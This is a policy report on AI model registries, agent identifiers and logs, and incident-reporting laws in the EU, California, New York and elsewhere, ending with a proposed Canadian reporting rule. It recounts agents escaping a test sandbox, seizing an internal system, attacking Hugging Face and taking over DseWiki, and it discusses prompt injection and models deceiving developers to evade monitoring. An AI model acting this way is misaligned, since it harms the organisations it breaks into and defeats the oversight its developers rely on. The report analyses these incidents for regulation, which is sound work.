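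Secrecy matters less for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can count its parameters and needs only the number of training tokens to complete the formula. If an open-weight model caused trouble, officials could use its registry entry to find the people who understand it best, but not to identify who was running the copies. Requiring everyone who downloads a model to register would burden students and hobbyists, and anyone planning a crime would ignore the rule. The duty to register should stay with the original developer and with companies that do a large amount of additional training.

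Registration would take modest effort and would let the government do three things. It could trace a fault that appeared at forty companies to a single model. It could also warn the developers who need to know about a threat. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, it could have asked every registered developer to check that its own tests were isolated. Finally, CAISI could learn of a powerful new model before its release, in time to request access.

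The register would be of little use unless a team that knows the subject reads the entries. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose, because disclosure does not by itself fix anything.

### Should Canada require a licence instead?

The strongest argument for licensing is that it makes the developer bear the burden of delay, and this argument is stronger when the possible harm is irreversible. The World Internet Conference recommends testing before deployment, with capability limits set in advance, for dangers that could spread widely and be hard to undo.

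Canada already requires many medical devices to be licensed before they can be sold. Health Canada can assess whether a pacemaker works safely because the device has a defined purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its risks depend partly on tools that other companies will add later, so officials asked to approve one would have few criteria for judging it. The likely results are refusals they can't justify, or approvals that developers and customers mistake for a guarantee of safety.

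The timing of a licence is equally awkward. Requiring one at release, like requiring registration at release, would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, and requiring one before training would have forced officials to predict the behaviour of a model that did not exist yet. Canada would also be acting almost alone. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires a model's developer even to evaluate it, and few of their testing bodies can act on what they find. A foreign laboratory that faced a long wait for a Canadian licence could launch everywhere else first.

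New York's registration requirement is close to licensing but stops short of it. A large developer may not operate there until it has filed its statement, but the law gives the office no express power to reject a complete and truthful one. Canada could add a short notice period by requiring developers to register a model, say, 30 days before release. CAISI could use that time to ask questions or run tests, and the developer would be free to release the model once the period ended. If the tests regularly found dangers that developers had missed, Parliament would have much better grounds for requiring a licence than it has now.

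## Should individual agents be identified and their actions logged?

An official could use a register of models to find out which model forty malfunctioning payments agents share, but not which of the many agents running on that model sent a particular payment, or on whose instructions. Knowing the model narrows the search very little, because nearly all of the 30 widely used agent products documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

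### One model, many agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session and its history. The forty companies would have at least forty instances between them. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned.

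Existing labels don't identify individual instances of an agent. A model's documentation describes all of its instances. A user account separates one customer's agents from another's, but not two agents working for the same customer. An API token, a code that software uses like a password to access a service, usually identifies a user or device, and only to that service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that IP addresses can change and that several people may share one. An agent can send its name with every request, but another program can impersonate it by sending the same name.

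The identifier in the 2024 paper combines a code for the system with a code for the instance, and it can link to other information, such as past incidents. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies one plane and links to its maintenance history.

A code is not much use to a victim unless someone is accountable for the agent. The 2025 paper therefore adds "identity binding", in which someone verifies a person's or company's identity and links it to the agent. The identity doesn't have to be public. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August workshop that works like a licence plate. A company registers its agent with an independent registry and receives a pseudonym for the agent to show. A website can ignore the pseudonym, check only that it exists, or ask the registry for more information. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them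 through legal process if the agent caused harm.

### Can a website check who is calling?

An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to a website, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. According to the 2024 paper, the encryption websites already use largely prevents alteration, and a digital signature exposes an invented identifier. The signature also has to be tied to what the agent sends, to stop someone from attaching a genuine identifier to a different agent.

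OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each of its web requests, and websites can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 30 products, and ChatGPT Agent was the only one that did this at the end of 2025. They found that seven products published stable names and IP addresses for websites to check, while six imitated ordinary browser traffic. They relied on public documents and did not test the agents, and practice may have changed since. OpenAI's signature shows only that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, so OpenAI would have to consult its own records to find the customer behind it.

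Some companies do not want their agents to be identified. After Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that its products were not authorised to use Amazon's store, Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block its shopping assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued and won a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026, but a US appeals court overturned it on August 4, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to win under anti-hacking law because the user, helped by Perplexity's tool, is the one who accesses the store. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law.

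The decision doesn't bind Canadian courts, and the case has not gone to trial. But it suggests that websites can't count on anti-hacking law to make agents identify themselves, so a government that wants identification would probably have to require it. The case also shows why a company might resist, since a large retailer that can recognise a rival's shopping agent can block it. A Canadian rule might have to limit dominant platforms' grounds for turning identified agents away.

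### Permissions, logs and handovers

A bank can use an identifier to find out who is responsible for the payments agent, but not whether the agent may spend $4,000. For that, the bank needs a record of the agent's permissions. The "agent profile" that Hadfield and colleagues propose would include what the agent may do and who approved it. For example, a finance manager could allow payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers already in the database. The bank or the software firm could then check each payment against those conditions before it goes through.

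An activity log records what an agent did with the permission it was given. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) distinguishes the deployer's logs from those of the services an agent uses. The deployer can see the whole task. A service such as a bank sees only the payments, but its log is useful in a dispute because the bank did not build or run the agent.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically, an advantage over human workers. Of the 30 products in the index, however, ten showed users detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and another six showed only summarised reasoning. For many of the business products, the public documents did not reveal whether anyone could monitor an individual run.

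Logs are harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the payments agent asks another company's agent to convert an invoice from euros, and the supplier receives the wrong amount. Each company's log could look correct on its own. An investigator would need a record of the handoff showing what the first agent asked for, what permission it passed on and what it got back.

The 2024 paper suggests linking each agent's identifier to those of the agents it creates. In its example, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates several others to make the calls. The telephone company records their identifiers, and the police follow the links back to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet providers, though more slowly. A user can also break the link by copying instructions into a new session by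 hand.

### The state of the standards

Two open standards have made it much easier to connect agents. The Model Context Protocol links an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent links agents to one another. At the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 products supported the Model Context Protocol. Six supported Agent2Agent, all of them business platforms. But connecting two agents does not by itself establish who is responsible for either.

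The main effort on logs is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project developing common conventions for recording which model ran, which tools it used and how agents interacted. With a shared format, an investigator could match the bank's log to the software firm's. ISED reports that organisations can already use OpenTelemetry to monitor Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

ChatGPT Agent signs requests using a published internet standard, but there is no adopted standard for registering agents. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an April draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's website, proposes a system modelled on domain names, with separate bodies to set policy, run the registry and sell registrations. It would tie each identity to a key inside a physical device, so that anyone who wanted a thousand fake identities would have to buy a thousand devices.

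Hadfield and colleagues say the field is at an early stage, but they think companies could start now using existing standards, without a new law. If Parliament did legislate, it would do better to require an identifier that others can verify than to name a specific protocol that may soon be obsolete.

### Who pays for twelve packages?

In ISED's shopping example, the agent buys twelve packages instead of one package of twelve. An identifier would add little, since the consumer already knows whose agent it was. The log entry for the order, together with the consumer's instruction and the product listing as the agent received it, would establish what happened.

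| What the records show | Where the mistake arose | Who would probably be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer asked for twelve packages | Instruction | Consumer |
| The consumer asked for one package of twelve and the listing was clear, but the agent entered a quantity of 12 | Agent | Business operating the agent, which might have a claim against the developer |
| The listing described a package of twelve as a single item | Listing | Shop |
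| The consumer set a limit of $30, but the agent spent $240 | Spending control | Business operating the agent |
| Hidden text on a web page told the agent to buy more | Attack | Attacker, and perhaps the business if its safeguards were poor |

The shop's records would show only an order for twelve packages, which looks like any other order. To tell whether the operator or the developer made the mistake, an investigator would also need the exact text the model received. If the operator's software had cut "one package of" from the instruction, the mistake would be the operator's.

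Even with a log, a court would have to decide whether the business could enforce any terms that made the user responsible for the agent's mistakes. The business that the consumer blames will usually hold the log, so a law that requires logs should also give the consumer a right to a copy.

Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that the law can't work properly on agents unless someone can identify the responsible party, trace the cause, establish who gave authority and, where money or serious risk is involved, ensure that funds are available for a remedy. Identifiers, logs and permission records could meet the first three conditions, but they don't ensure that a company has the money to refund anyone.

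### Rules in other countries

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI describes the risks of agents and recommends technical and other measures for deploying them responsibly, according to ISED. The framework is guidance, so a Canadian copy would resemble the federal voluntary code on generative AI, with more detail on agents.

The EU's binding rules are broader and only partly cover agents. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not to identify the instance. Its postponed rules for high-risk systems require them to be able to record events automatically, but shopping and paying suppliers are not high-risk uses. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products covers software and can oblige a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which gives companies a reason to keep good records. It would probably not help the consumer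 with twelve packages, because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for an unwanted purchase.

US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry for agents that act on users' behalf, according to the commercial website Enterprise DNA. The Act was still a proposal when the site described it.

### The autonomy passport

Wasif (2026) introduced Canadian readers to the "autonomy passport" in *Canada's AI Future in a Whirlwind of Change*, describing it as registration combined with a statutory recall or "kill switch". The original proposal, in the Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025), separates the two, and the passport is only the registration. Before releasing an agent that can, for example, handle money, control devices or run code, a company would tell the US government what the agent can do, where it can operate, how the company tested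 it and whom to call in an emergency.

A separate recommendation on recall would let the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency quickly suspend a problematic deployment. Highly capable agents would be limited to pre-approved actions, and the group also wants a qualified professional to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure.

The passport's trigger would certainly cover the payments agent, which a compute threshold might not. But most useful agents can run code or handle money, so the register could consist largely of coding assistants and shopping tools. It would also list products, not individual running agents, and would miss internal prototypes, as would any register tied to release. Canada could adopt the proposal's emergency contact and professional approval of large payments without creating a passport for every agent.

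### Privacy, volume and evasion

If an agent does someone's shopping, banking and correspondence, its log records much of that person's private life. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that governments or companies could abuse such records, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of their activity passes through the deployer. Websites could also use identifiers like cookies, to follow an agent from site to site and infer what its user wants.

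Hadfield and colleagues propose "pairwise" pseudonyms, which normally means that each website sees a different one. This would prevent shops from combining their records on a customer, but it would also prevent two victims of the same agent from connecting their complaints. Only the registry could do that, so it would need a duty to look for patterns. For the logs, *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests giving each party only the detail it needs. A regulator could receive totals and would have to justify any request for a named person's records.

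The volume of logs is a problem mainly because someone has to read them. OpenAI had warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody connected them. Logs can leave out minor actions. The payments agent's log should include each payment and any change to a supplier's bank details, but it need not include every email the agent opened. Automated monitoring can also flag a suspicious action without storing the rest. Some business customers have contracts under which the AI company keeps no logs, so a law requiring logs would have to override those contracts or make the customer keep the logs.

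Self-hosted agents are harder to identify because someone who runs an agent at home has no deployer to issue an identifier. If websites required one, that person might have to switch to a large company's product. The 2024 paper points to Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites, as a model for giving these users identifiers.

That would help honest users, but someone planning an attack won't apply. An agent that imitates a person can also avoid being asked for an identifier. One product in the index, from Browser Use, is marketed as bypassing anti-bot systems and browsing "like a human". Websites can still limit how much any unidentified visitor does. A cap on searches might have slowed the agent that probed Library and Archives Canada.

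Forged or stolen credentials could also put the blame on an innocent person, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence. Keys stored in hardware are harder to steal, but they don't help if someone hijacks a genuine agent through prompt injection, because the agent will then send a harmful request with a valid signature.

A certificate of an agent's good behaviour can be worse than none. The 2025 paper cites the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. ISED reports that independent services now test agents and attest to their behaviour, so someone would have to check those services too. An identifier meant only to show who is responsible for an agent is easier to get right.

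### Where a mandatory rule could work

In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with identifiers and thought services should stay open to agents without them. They considered the most promising places to require identification to be large financial transactions and contact with people.

Payments are the best place for Canada to start. Banks already verify their customers, every transaction leaves a record, and the amount provides a simple threshold. If a business offers agents that can spend money, Parliament could require it to keep the instruction, permission and order for each purchase, and to give the customer a copy on request. People who run their own agents would not have to keep logs, but a bank could ask for an identifier before letting such an agent move a large sum. Telephone companies could apply a similar rule to agents that make calls in bulk.

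Requiring large commercial deployers to sign their agents' web requests also looks practical, since OpenAI already does this for one product. If the agents that edited DseWiki had signed their requests, the moderators would have known in June whom to contact. The requirement would not cover traffic that left a company's systems by a route the company didn't know about, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

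A rule that every agent on the open web must identify itself would not work yet, because websites can't reliably tell which visitors are agents. For agents outside the mandatory rule, *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests considering compliance when deciding liability. For example, if the consumer with twelve packages sued an operator that had kept no log, the court could require the operator to prove that its agent had followed the instruction.

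## What incidents must be reported in other jurisdictions?

A company can keep its activity logs private unless a customer, court or regulator can ask for them. A reporting law requires the company to disclose incidents without being asked. As of December 2026, developers of frontier models have this duty in the European Union and California, and New York's begins on January 1, 2027. The deadlines are short, but the laws define reportable incidents narrowly. California interprets its law as not having required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

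### Two duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of harm that count, whether the AI system causes them directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
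- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The company that supplies the system must report to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety. It must do so within 2 days of becoming aware of the incident if it disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 days if somebody died, and 15 days in other cases. ISED notes that a deployer must also report to the authority, after informing the supplier.

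Schwab and colleagues count this duty, Article 73, among those in force, but it covers only high-risk systems. Few companies, if any, will have a system that the law classes as high-risk until the EU's postponed rules for such systems take effect. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

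Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. It matters more for agents because it applies to the model whatever job the agent does. The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European AI Office "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues point out that if a duty has no set deadline, it is unclear when a company has breached it.

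The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the missing periods for developers that sign it. They agree to send a first report within these times of learning that their model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

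They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A developer that doesn't sign must still report but has no fixed deadline.

The two duties send reports to different offices. The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, reduced this split slightly by having some suppliers of AI systems report directly to the AI Office. Even so, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. If the same model failed in a hospital and in a bank, two authorities could each investigate only one of the failures.

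### California and the states that followed

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires any developer of a model above 10^26 operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues quote the four events that qualify. Put briefly, they are:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
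- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises the qualifying dangers as help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime and loss of control.

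The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to the text of the statute on Counsel Stack, the report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports.

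Nobody can obtain these reports through a public records request. CalMatters (2025) reports that the office will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O’Melveny, but only from developers above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report.

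According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those involving actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York adopted California's definition. An earlier version of its RAISE Act had used thresholds of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The state kept its 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), says that SB 53 also inspired a framework in Illinois, Senate Bill 315. Illinois may still define reportable incidents differently, as New York's first version did, so anyone drafting a Canadian rule should compare the Illinois definition with California's clause by clause.

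| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | In force | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Trigger | Four kinds of serious harm | The same four harms | Four kinds of critical safety incident | California's definition |
| Who reports | Supplier, and deployer after informing the supplier | Developer of the model | Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers under the Act |
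| Recipient and access | National market surveillance authority, which must protect trade secrets | European AI Office, with the same protection | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from records requests | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
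| Clock starts | Company becomes aware of the incident | Under the Code, developer learns its model was involved | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | Administrative fines | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

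### South Korea and China

South Korea has legislated on frontier models, but Schwab and colleagues found its incident reporting provisions in 2026 guidelines for the financial sector. The guidelines ask financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has happened or may happen. They are voluntary, and companies face no consequence under them for failing to report. A draft notification under Korea's AI Basic Act, which was out for consultation in the summer, covers operators of models above the compute threshold and may fill part of the gap.

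China requires incident reports under its rules on content and cyber security. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it and report to the authorities. General cyber security rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report significant incidents within hours. If an agent disrupted a Chinese company's network, the cyber security rules could require a report, but the network's operator would have to make it, much as a designated bank would under Canada's Bill C-8.

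### Would a break-in or an escape count?

In California, whether an incident must be reported usually depends on whether someone was injured. If a developer loses control of an agent and nobody is hurt, the loss-of-control clause does not apply. The deception clause requires no injury, but it is hard to satisfy because the model must have deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether this happened, and it has an interest in finding that it did not. The EU Act has no equivalent clause, so a loss of control is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms.

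SB 53's clause on unauthorised access covers people or programs that get at a frontier model's weights. It does not cover a model that gets into another company's servers, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a cyber attack by a model could fall under the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Whether the deadline would have applied in July is arguable. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, which would exclude OpenAI's prototype, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was already on sale.

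Whether SB 53 covers incidents during internal testing is less clear than press coverage suggests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion that Sidhu and colleagues quote appears only in the deception clause and covers only evaluations designed to bring out deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Incident reports must also state whether the incident was associated with internal use, a requirement that would make little sense if internal incidents never counted. An internal test that killed someone would probably be reportable.

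The simpler explanation for California's position is therefore that no one was injured. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published in Mission Local, Pho (2026) reported on September 9 that the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack to have met the reporting threshold. The article adds that California's frontier AI law also did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's systems or the takeover of the German website DseWiki by AI agents.

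OpenAI itself asked California in August to change the law so that developers must monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The governor's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was meant to be updated as threats evolve. But there is a case for the high threshold. ISED warns that a loose definition of a serious incident could lead to over-reporting and burden companies unreasonably. An emergency services office that received a report of every failed test would also soon stop reading them.

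No binding law in California or the EU requires a developer to report a near miss. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California does not even require a company to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice defines near misses, but Schwab and colleagues explain that a developer has to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Even then, the AI Office would probably learn of it fastest through an update to the developer's safety documents. Korea's voluntary guidelines are stricter, because a concern that an incident may occur is enough to call for a report.

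Reporting deadlines matter more when near misses must be reported. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack a day after linking it to its agents, so neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline would have led to earlier disclosure. But if the clock had started on July 5, when OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system, a report would have been due on July 8 under a 72-hour rule and on July 10 under a five-day rule, both before the attack began on July 11. Under California's 15-day rule, it would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

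All of these deadlines also depend on the company noticing the incident, and automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

### How the definitions lose incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compared SB 53 with the EU Act as part of a larger exercise to determine which AI incidents should set off an international response. They drew up eight criteria from existing AI rules and from fields such as public health, banking and aviation. They applied these to ten documented cases, asking at each step what evidence would have been available and whether the case should go further. Five cases called for escalation, two for an alert, and three for no international response.

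The exercise worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. It worked less well for harm that builds slowly or that someone narrowly averts. The researchers trace this to four features of current rules, including both laws.

Most reporting triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model helping someone with a biological weapon but will not see what that person does next, and the people who later see the harm may not know that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", and it is a strong argument for a legal duty to report, because the only party that sees the danger early has the least reason to report it. They contrast AI law with the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many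 people fall ill.

Both laws also assess incidents one at a time. Users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image could look minor on its own, but the combined harm was severe. European financial rules already address this problem by requiring firms to add together computer incidents that share a root cause. The same approach would suit agents. If the payments agent lost a small sum at each of forty companies, none of the losses would be a serious incident, but the fault in the model would still be worth knowing about.

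The phrase "serious harm to a person's health" in the EU Act gives developers no measurable threshold. SB 53's figures are precise but so high that they exclude moderately severe events, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. The financial rules use measurable but lower triggers, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

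Finally, both laws are written for incidents that have a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people by the paper's count, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but no single day's conversations amount to an incident. The paper proposes that regulators track the normal rate of such harms and require a report when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud. This idea is more useful for chatbots than for agents, whose worst failures this year were distinct events.

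The criticisms of the two laws are convincing because anyone can check them against the definitions. The stress test supports these criticisms less than the paper's title implies. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria, not the statutes, on only ten cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. They also describe California's clause on stolen weights as covering property damage, but the version Sidhu and colleagues quote requires death or bodily injury. If that version is right, the law is even narrower than Gomez and colleagues thought.

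Better thresholds would not cover one of the three discarded cases. In that case, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Under the paper's criteria, this was not an AI incident because the AI did not cause the harm. To learn about such users, a government would need a separate duty to report threats, with its own privacy safeguards.

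### Countries with no duty at all

Half of the twenty jurisdictions in an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues have no duty of their own to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. The study found no duty at all in eight: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The other two, France and Germany, have only the EU's rules.

Reporting duties elsewhere are mostly weak. The study found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are EU provisions, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own generative AI. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty in force. India has left penalties out of some of its proposals in the hope that companies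 will be more open if a report can't be used to punish them.

The study looked for rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so Canada's place on the list does not take into account the privacy breaches and transport accidents that Canadian companies must report whatever the cause. Canada is also better placed than most of the eight to add a duty, because it already has a body that evaluates AI, CAISI. According to Schwab and colleagues, only Canada and the United Arab Emirates have institutions that could support a reporting duty but do not yet have the duty itself.

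In a wider review of 24 countries as of August 31, 2026, the World Internet Conference also found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review counted voluntary arrangements and policy as well as law, so the share of countries that legally require reporting is probably lower.

Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample requires a single company or public body to report on what it controls. None of the twenty jurisdictions, including the EU and California, has a body whose job is to compare reports across developers and look for the same failure in several models.

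### Have the duties produced any reports?

There is no clear public evidence yet that the duties in force have led to any report, published summary or fine. Neither Gomez and colleagues, writing in April, nor KQED, writing in July, mentions one. Developers may still have filed reports, because California's are confidential and the EU has no duty to publish its own. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, but it could have done that without filing anything under SB 53.

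The first official information should come from California. Each January 1, starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A total of zero would be hard to interpret because it could mean that no frontier model hurt anyone, that developers missed or hid incidents, or that the definition excludes nearly everything that went wrong in 2026. To tell these apart, the office would need to know which events companies considered reporting but judged to be below the threshold, and SB 53 does not require companies to disclose those.

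## What incident reporting rule could Canada adopt?

Canadian privacy law requires companies to keep a record of every breach, including those too minor to report. When a company reports no breaches, an official can therefore check whether it had any and how it decided not to report them. A workable AI rule could include the same requirement, and most of its other parts also exist somewhere in Canadian law. Parliament could require developers of frontier models, and large businesses that run agents, to notify a federal office within 72 hours of learning that an agent has seriously harmed someone, entered another organisation's system without permission or escaped from a test. They would then file a fuller report within 30 days.

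### The channels Canada already has

Six federal reporting schemes could apply to an incident involving an agent, though none was designed for agents. The privacy scheme is in section 10.1 of the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000). Organizations must record minor breaches and notify the people affected by serious ones, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *What you need to know about mandatory reporting of breaches*.

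The *Canada Consumer Product Safety Act* (2010) requires everyone in the supply chain for consumer products to report incidents. A shop that learns of an incident must tell both the minister and its supplier. If the manufacturer is abroad, the importer must write the detailed report, which is due within 10 days, according to the National Law Review. Medical devices and transport have their own regulations.

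Banks and insurers report incidents to the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). OSFI's *Technology and Cyber Security Incident Reporting* (2021) defines reportable incidents broadly. An incident can qualify because it happened at a supplier, because the bank called in its lawyers, or because the bank has already told the police or another regulator.

Bill C-8 received royal assent on June 15, 2026, and enacted the *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (Government of Canada, 2026), which covers operators in finance, telecommunications, energy and transportation. These operators will have to report incidents to the Communications Security Establishment and send a copy to their own regulator. These duties were not yet in force in the Government of Canada's consolidated text of June 21. They take effect when cabinet brings them into force, and Osler (2026) expects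 regulations to supply many of the details.

| Channel | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Breach that creates a real risk of significant harm to an individual | Organisation that controls the information | As soon as feasible after determining that a breach occurred |
| Consumer products | Death or serious harm to health, including harm that one could reasonably have expected | Manufacturer, importer and seller | 2 days, then a fuller report from the manufacturer or importer |
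| Medical devices | Death or serious deterioration in health, or a failure that could cause it if repeated | Manufacturer and importer | 10 days, or 30 if nobody suffered serious harm |
| Transport | Accidents and listed incidents involving aircraft, ships, trains and pipelines | Mainly the operator | As soon as possible, with remaining details within 30 days |
| Banks and insurers | Actual or potential impact on operations, systems or information | The institution | 24 hours |
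| Critical cyber systems | Incident that interferes, or may interfere, with a vital service or the system behind it | Designated operator | At most 72 hours, once in force |

### What falls between them

If a bank's AI payments agent sent money to the wrong accounts, the bank would have to tell the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) within a day. Forty furniture wholesalers with the same problem would probably not have to tell anyone, because the error would not have leaked personal information or hurt anybody, and wholesalers do not run a vital service.

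If an agent broke into a Canadian company similar to Hugging Face, the company would have to report the intrusion only if it put personal information at real risk. The agent's developer would probably not have to report it under PIPEDA, because the developer did not control the information. No Canadian scheme would have covered the warning signs inside OpenAI in early July, when the agents had harmed nobody outside the company.

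These gaps all arise because each scheme puts the duty to report on a business whose own data, product or service is involved. When one company's agent damages another's system, the victim may have to report, but it often can't tell that an agent was responsible or whose agent it was. The developer may know both but doesn't have to report the incident.

Some gaps should stay open. The consumer who received twelve packages needs a refund, and Ottawa doesn't need to hear about it.

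### What should count as serious?

In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting adverse event reporting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, then reviewing the incoming reports regularly and widening the list if necessary. Broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried important reports under trivial ones. Their example of gradual widening is California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times as new threats appeared.

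But they also want criteria broad enough to catch dangers that nobody foresaw, and a short list of harms is bad at that. Parliament could get some of both by defining part of the list by what the agent did, whatever the damage turned out to be. For example, a developer or large deployer could have to report when:

- an agent's actions cause death, serious injury or a large financial loss, adding together losses that share a cause
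- an agent takes control of another organisation's system, or opens non-public data on it, without permission
- an agent escapes from a test environment, or takes administrator control of a system that nobody gave it

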